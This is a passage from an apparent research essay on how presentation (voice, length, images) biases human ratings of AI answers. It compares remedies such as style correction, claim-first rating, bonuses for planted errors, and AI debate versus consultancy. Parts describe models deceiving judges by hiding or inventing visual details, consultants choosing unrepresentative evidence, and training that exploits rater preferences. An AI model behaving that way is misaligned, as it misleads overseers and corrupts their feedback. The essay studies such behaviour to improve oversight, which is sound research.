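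*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Scale's platform, estimates that formatting had a γ of 0.31 when people spoke a question and read the reply, but only 0.07 when they heard the reply with a transcript on the screen. Correcting for length and formatting can change which model scores higher. Among models that answered in speech, Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio and GPT-4o Audio scored 1060 and 1059 before the correction, and 1075 and 1102 after it. Grok Voice rose from 1024 to 1093, mostly because the correction removed its disadvantage in length.

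Style may matter most when raters see little difference in substance. *VisionArena* (2024), which collected votes on answers about images, found that correcting for style greatly changed the rankings for image captions. It suggests that people choose by style when both captions are reasonable. Some models with unusually long answers dropped in the corrected rankings, which could mean that their training had already exploited this preference.

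A company can make the same correction before training by subtracting the estimated style bonus from each reward. In the invented example, subtracting the full 0.2 would keep the share of illustrated answers at 10%. If the company estimated the bonus at only 0.15, the remaining 0.05 would still raise the share to about 15%.

The correction covers only features that somebody has thought to measure, and the warmth of a voice or the realism of a picture is harder to measure than length. The correction can also remove too much. If students prefer illustrated answers because the images help them check the textbook, subtracting the whole bonus penalises a useful feature. Votes alone can't show how much of the bonus comes from this help, so the company would need an experiment with planted errors to learn how much to remove.

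It is often simpler to remove differences between audio replies before anyone votes. Huo and colleagues recommend equalising loudness, and Scale's platform compares only voices of the same gender and starts both replies at the same moment. Images have no setting comparable to volume that can be equalised.

### Rating the claims before the presentation

Raters could instead judge an answer's claims before they see or hear the answer itself. They would mark errors in a transcript or a list of claims, and could not change their marks once the full answer appeared. The claims have to come first because photographs can keep influencing people after being removed from view. Raters could still vote on presentation, but the company would count those votes only when comparing answers that had passed the first stage.

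In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts. Some people read the answers, and others heard the same words. About nine people in each group rated each answer. Readers and listeners preferred the same answer on only 53 of the prompts, about what chance would produce.

Some of the disagreement was noise, since agreement rose when preferences were stronger. But the format also shifted preferences in different directions on different prompts, by more than chance would explain. When a prompt made sense only with the earlier conversation, the two groups preferred different answers 68% of the time, compared with 35% for other prompts. Listeners may pay more attention to whether a reply fits the conversation, though the study can't confirm that.

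A voice assistant trained on ratings of transcripts could turn out noticeably different from one trained on ratings of audio. Because the study measured preferences, it doesn't show whether readers or listeners would catch more errors. Readers gave about 40% more credit for length than listeners did, so using transcripts would remove the influence of the voice but strengthen the preference for long answers.

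A list of separate claims might avoid the length problem, at least if raters judged each claim alone. Software can prepare such lists, as Miroyan and colleagues showed when they paired claims with citations to analyse votes, but they didn't test their system as an aid for raters. The list would also need to include visual claims in charts and screenshots. If the software missed a false claim in a chart, the rater would approve the text and see the chart only when voting on presentation.

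### Paying raters to find errors

Scale's app switches people to whichever model they voted for, according to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown, the first real-world benchmark for voice AI*. This gives them a reason to vote honestly and carefully, but it rewards choosing the assistant they would enjoy using. Someone who believes false answers because the voice is pleasant will probably be happy with the switch.

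A company that wanted raters to look for errors could plant some and pay a bonus for each one they found. It would also need to deduct money for false alarms, since otherwise the best policy would be to flag everything. If the bonus is b and the deduction is d, flagging a claim pays when the chance that it is wrong exceeds

d / (b + d)

With a bonus of £1 and a deduction of 25p, raters should flag any claim they think has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The company can therefore make raters more or less strict by changing the deduction, but that alone won't make them better at telling true claims from false ones.

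Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, but a bonus won't help a rater who can't understand the evidence for a medical claim. The planted errors would also have to resemble the model's real ones, which change as training removes the errors that raters notice. No published study seems to have measured whether such payments help people catch errors in spoken or illustrated answers.

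## Debate and other aids for judging claims about images

Debate is meant to help raters find errors by giving them better information, rather than by paying them to look harder. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is easier to refute than to defend. The judge might recognise a flaw when an opponent points it out, even if they would never have found it alone.

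### One question, three procedures

*Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) illustrates debate with a photograph of a small boat on a canal. The question is whether the blue umbrella is under the black one. We will suppose the right answer is no.

With direct answering, the judge looks at the photograph and decides without help.

In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. A consultant arguing for "yes" might say that the black canopy covers the top of the blue one. The judge could ask which umbrella is closer to the camera, but the reply would come from the same consultant. Researchers often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. This imitates the worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

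In a debate, a second AI argues for "no". It might reply that the black umbrella only looks higher because its owner is standing further back in the boat. A judge who can see the photograph now knows where to look, but one who can't has to decide which of two contradictory accounts is more believable.

### A judge that sees what the debaters see

Kenton and colleagues compared the three procedures on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. One task used college-level questions with images from the MMMU benchmark, with the answer choices cut down to one right and one wrong. The judge could see the image. Language models played every part, including the judge. Of these models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted images, so on this task it judged arguments made by copies of itself.

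The judge did significantly worse with consultancy than with debate or direct answering. Debate and direct answering did not differ reliably (p = 0.11). This isn't very surprising, since debate is meant for a judge who is weaker than the debaters, and here the judge had the same abilities and saw the same picture. In text tasks where only the debaters could read the source article, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than with direct answering.

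Kenton and colleagues also had the AI argue for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 71% of the image questions. Compared with consultancy, debate led the judge to reject more of the AI's wrong choices but also more of its right ones, and overall accuracy on the image questions was about the same. For the two changes to cancel out when 71% of choices are right, the rejection rate has to rise about 2.4 times as much for wrong choices as for right ones. This makes debate preferable to consultancy when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

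Because the judge saw the image under every procedure, the experiment can't show what the image itself did to its verdicts.

### Two models that see and one that only reads

Adhikari and Lapata tested debate with a judge that could not see the image. The debaters were four vision-language models, which accept both images and text: two versions of Molmo, plus LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge, a text-only model, read each debater's description of the image and a transcript of two rounds of argument.

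The questions came from three benchmarks, MMMU, MME (yes-or-no questions about what an image shows) and MathVista (mathematical reasoning about pictures). Two models debated a question only when their answers differed, and each defended its own answer. The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions.

| Model | Answering alone | Judge after debate | Judge after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 60.5% | 59.9% |
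| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 59.3% | 46.5% |

The large gains for the weaker models are less impressive than they look, because a weak model usually faces a better opponent, and the judge can gain a lot just by siding with that opponent. Qwen2.5-VL is the harder test, and there debate beat the model's own answers by 5.5 percentage points but consultancy by only 0.6. The results got worse when one debater was much better than the other, as when Qwen2.5-VL faced Molmo-O on MME.

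Debate made persuasion follow accuracy more closely than consultancy did. In debates, a model's share of wins roughly matched how often it was right. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the arguments. The judge was a larger model than the debaters, with about 32 billion parameters compared with about seven billion for each debater. It couldn't see the images but was probably better at reasoning, and a good description of the diagram may be enough to answer a MathVista question. A comparison in which the judge read the two descriptions without any debate would have settled this, but the experiment didn't include one.

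Holding debates only when the models disagree also misses the errors that both models make. If both wrongly say that the blue umbrella is under the black one, neither argues for "no" and the judge never sees the question. Their agreement may look reassuring even though both are wrong, as with the two car verdicts from GPT-5.1.

Adhikari and Lapata then trained four models on the judge's written reasoning. Overall accuracy rose for all four, from 56.0% to 62.3% for the weakest and from 73.0% to 77.2% for the strongest, Qwen2.5-VL. The way the judge hears the arguments can also affect the trained model. On MathVista, training on reasoning from consultancy lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70.3% to 58.5%, while training on reasoning from debates resulted in 71.5%.

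### Whether to hide the picture

Hiding the picture protects the judge from its influence only if the words that replace it are less persuasive. In the celebrity quiz by Newman, Garry and colleagues, written descriptions of irrelevant photographs raised belief in the claims about as much as the photographs did.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), a preprint, gives its text-only judge instructions that may make this problem worse. The judge must list each debater's premises, score them from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility, and check those with full marks against the same debater's description of the image. A premise earns credibility partly by being detailed, but a debater can invent details. The check would catch a debater who described one umbrella and then argued about two, but it would miss a debater who invented the same umbrella both times.

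Hiding the umbrella photograph also removes the best evidence. A sighted judge might settle the question at a glance, while a judge who only reads has to compare two accounts that may be equally detailed and consistent. Hiding the chilli photograph would not deprive the judge of any evidence. It would be sensible to hide illustrative images and show evidential ones, but somebody has to classify them, and the sea urchin photograph shows that designers can get this wrong.

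Another option is for the judge to read the debate, record a provisional verdict, and then see the image and decide again. Showing the image would be worthwhile if the second verdicts were more accurate than the first, but not if judges mostly switched towards whichever debater's story the image resembled. Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial access to the image, but they haven't tested this.

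### People who can't see the image

Blind people who ask an AI about a photograph are in much the same position as the text-only judge. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied this position by having participants judge a model's answers without seeing the images.

In one example, the model must identify the time of day in a photograph. It answers "noon", with the explanation that the building has a clock and the shadows suggest the sun is at its peak. The correct answer is "afternoon". The explanation sounds convincing, but it omits the time shown on the clock.

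He and colleagues designed two scores to warn people about such explanations. For the first, visual fidelity, one AI turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image and another looks at the image and answers them. The score is the share answered "yes", which was 0.50 here. The second, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out the other answers. A program estimates how strongly the explanation supports each option once the answers themselves have been masked. It gave 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, 0.01 for morning and next to nothing for dawn, so the score was

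0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) ≈ 0.57

Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a clear warning.

On questions about everyday images, showing people this product alongside the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected right answers 5.3 points less often. A warning that merely made people suspicious would have led them to reject more right answers, so the scores seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, participants could answer "unsure", and the researchers left those responses out, so part of the gain could come from a change in which questions people answered "unsure".

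People seem to have followed the number without thinking much about what it measured. When the researchers kept the numbers but changed their label, such as to a general "AI confidence", people's accuracy hardly changed. The aid's usefulness therefore depends on how well the AI checks the image. The scores were also less dependable on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. When GPT-4o answered questions about these photographs, the combined score was slightly higher on average for answers marked wrong than for those marked right. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to an answer key that rejected some valid answers.

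This method gives the judge an independent check of the explanation against the image, but not the opposing argument that a debate would provide. Every participant judged without seeing the image, so the study can't show how close the scores come to replacing it.

### Who chooses which part to show

Debaters could instead point to parts of the image. *Debate with Images* applies this idea to deception, in which a model understands a picture correctly but hides a fact, exaggerates what it can see or invents a detail. The paper introduces MM-DeceptionBench, a set of image-based scenarios that test for this behaviour. Several AI agents examine each case from opposing viewpoints and must support their claims with concrete visual evidence, which helps to reveal misleading answers that a single AI judge may miss.

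In the boat photograph, an agent defending "yes" would have to show where the black canopy covers the blue one. That would give a human judge a specific claim to check instead of a vague one. This requirement would help less with omissions, because an agent can point to a real part of the picture and leave out the rest.

Some experiments use a small image-recognition program as the judge. It has to name what is in a picture, such as a handwritten digit, after seeing only four of the picture's 36 squares. In consultancy, a much stronger agent names an answer and picks all four squares. In debate, that agent picks two and an opponent picks the other two.

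There are 58,905 ways to choose four squares, and a few of them can make a 3 look like an 8. The judge had learned from randomly chosen squares, so it treated whatever it saw as a fair sample. As the consultant searched harder for persuasive squares, accuracy fell. At full strength, accuracy was between 3 and 23 percentage points lower than with random squares, depending on the set of pictures. When an opponent chose half of the squares, accuracy stayed close to what it was with random squares.

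Debate lost most of its advantage when the judge was trained on squares that the agents had chosen. When a judge trained this way was also told the agent's answer, its accuracy on handwritten digits was 94.4% with consultancy and at most 94.1% with debate. The opponent in a debate had mainly been protecting judges without this training from unrepresentative evidence.

A person reviewing screenshots selected by an agent may be more like the naive judge. Telling reviewers that the agent chose the screenshots could help, but these programs learned from many examples labeled with the right answers, and reviewers seldom get that kind of feedback.

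### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Most of these experiments used models as judges because models are cheap and quick. Kenton and colleagues ran about five million model calls, which would be impossible with people. But the results apply to human overseers only if people respond to the arguments similarly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human and AI judges on written debates. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, in three turns each of up to 100 words. The five human experiments included 507 people in total. The table shows how often judges chose the right statement before and after a debate.

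| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

The gain for people was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and people who saw a consultancy instead did not improve (51% before, 49% after). Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved, Gemma-3-4B got much worse, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew many of the facts, so they had less to learn from debate.

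The human result is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. The percentages mean 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. With two options, guessing would give about 46, so people would have made about half of the improvement by dropping their first opinion and guessing. The final score is also not reliably better than guessing, and the final difference between debate and consultancy is too small to rule out chance in groups of this size.

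In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about it. Their final judgments correlated with the truth at 0.41 after debates and 0.20 after consultancies. Debate therefore looks more promising for people than some results from model judges suggest, at least in writing.

Carro and colleagues got their best human results by combining several people's verdicts and giving confident ones more weight. Accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but if a photograph makes everyone more likely to answer "true", voting won't correct that bias.

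Using models in place of people is even more doubtful when claims involve pictures or voices. A text-only model can't be swayed by a photograph because it never receives one. Models that accept images or sound have their own biases, such as GPT-5's preference for answers that reasoned with images, but these may not match human biases. A model can also refer to the whole transcript while it decides, whereas a person listening to a debate has to remember the earlier speeches.

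### When people hear the argument

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations rather than debates, and varied the format in which human judges received them. Each judge saw or heard 40 questions with a system's answers and accepted or rejected each answer. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were right. Judges earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

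Seven groups of 75 people took part. One group heard only the answers, and another also heard how confident the system was. The other five got the confidence plus an explanation, which was a sentence or a paragraph from Wikipedia, or a one-sentence summary written by the researchers. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Given with the answer | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not tested | 57.2% |
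| Confidence | not tested | 68.1% |
| Confidence and a summary | not tested | 71.3% |
| Confidence and one sentence | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| Confidence and a paragraph | 77.6% | 70.4% |

One sentence worked about equally well whether people read it or heard it. The paragraph worked significantly better when people read it, and hearing it was not reliably better than hearing the confidence alone. This would make sense if the trouble with speech is that people can't go back over it. If the voice instead made every answer more believable, it should have affected the single sentence too.

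The drop from 77.6% to 70.4% probably occurred because listeners were worse than readers at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers of the paragraph accepted 30% of the wrong answers and therefore about 85% of the right ones. If the whole drop came from a change in how readily people believed answers, listeners would have had to accept roughly 95% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, or become extremely suspicious. That 55% would be far higher than the 40% of wrong answers accepted by people who heard only the confidence.

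Many of the mistakes came from evidence that was true but irrelevant. One question asked how many teams play in baseball's National League. The system answered 30, and its evidence said that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, "with 15 teams in each league". The right answer was there, but many people missed it. Debate is supposed to help in cases like this, because an opponent could have pointed out the 15.

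But a spoken debate would also be much longer than the paragraphs, which took 30 to 40 seconds to hear. Nearly 65% of listeners found even those too long. The debates that Carro and colleagues used could run to 600 words, or about four minutes at an ordinary speaking pace. By the end, a listener may remember that the second debater answered the first but not whether the answer was good. A transcript would help listeners who are willing to read it.

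Short turns and distinct voices might make a spoken debate easier to follow, and listeners could ask a debater to repeat a point. None of the experiments here tested this, and none had people judge debates about images. Researchers could start with debates about photographs like the one of the boat and give each judge one of four versions: written or spoken, with or without the photograph. The debaters' words should be the same in every version. Across the set, debaters should argue for the right answer no better or worse than for the wrong one, so that judges couldn't succeed by picking the better speaker. Some photographs should settle the question and others should only illustrate it, because hiding the photograph could help judges with one kind and hurt them with the other.
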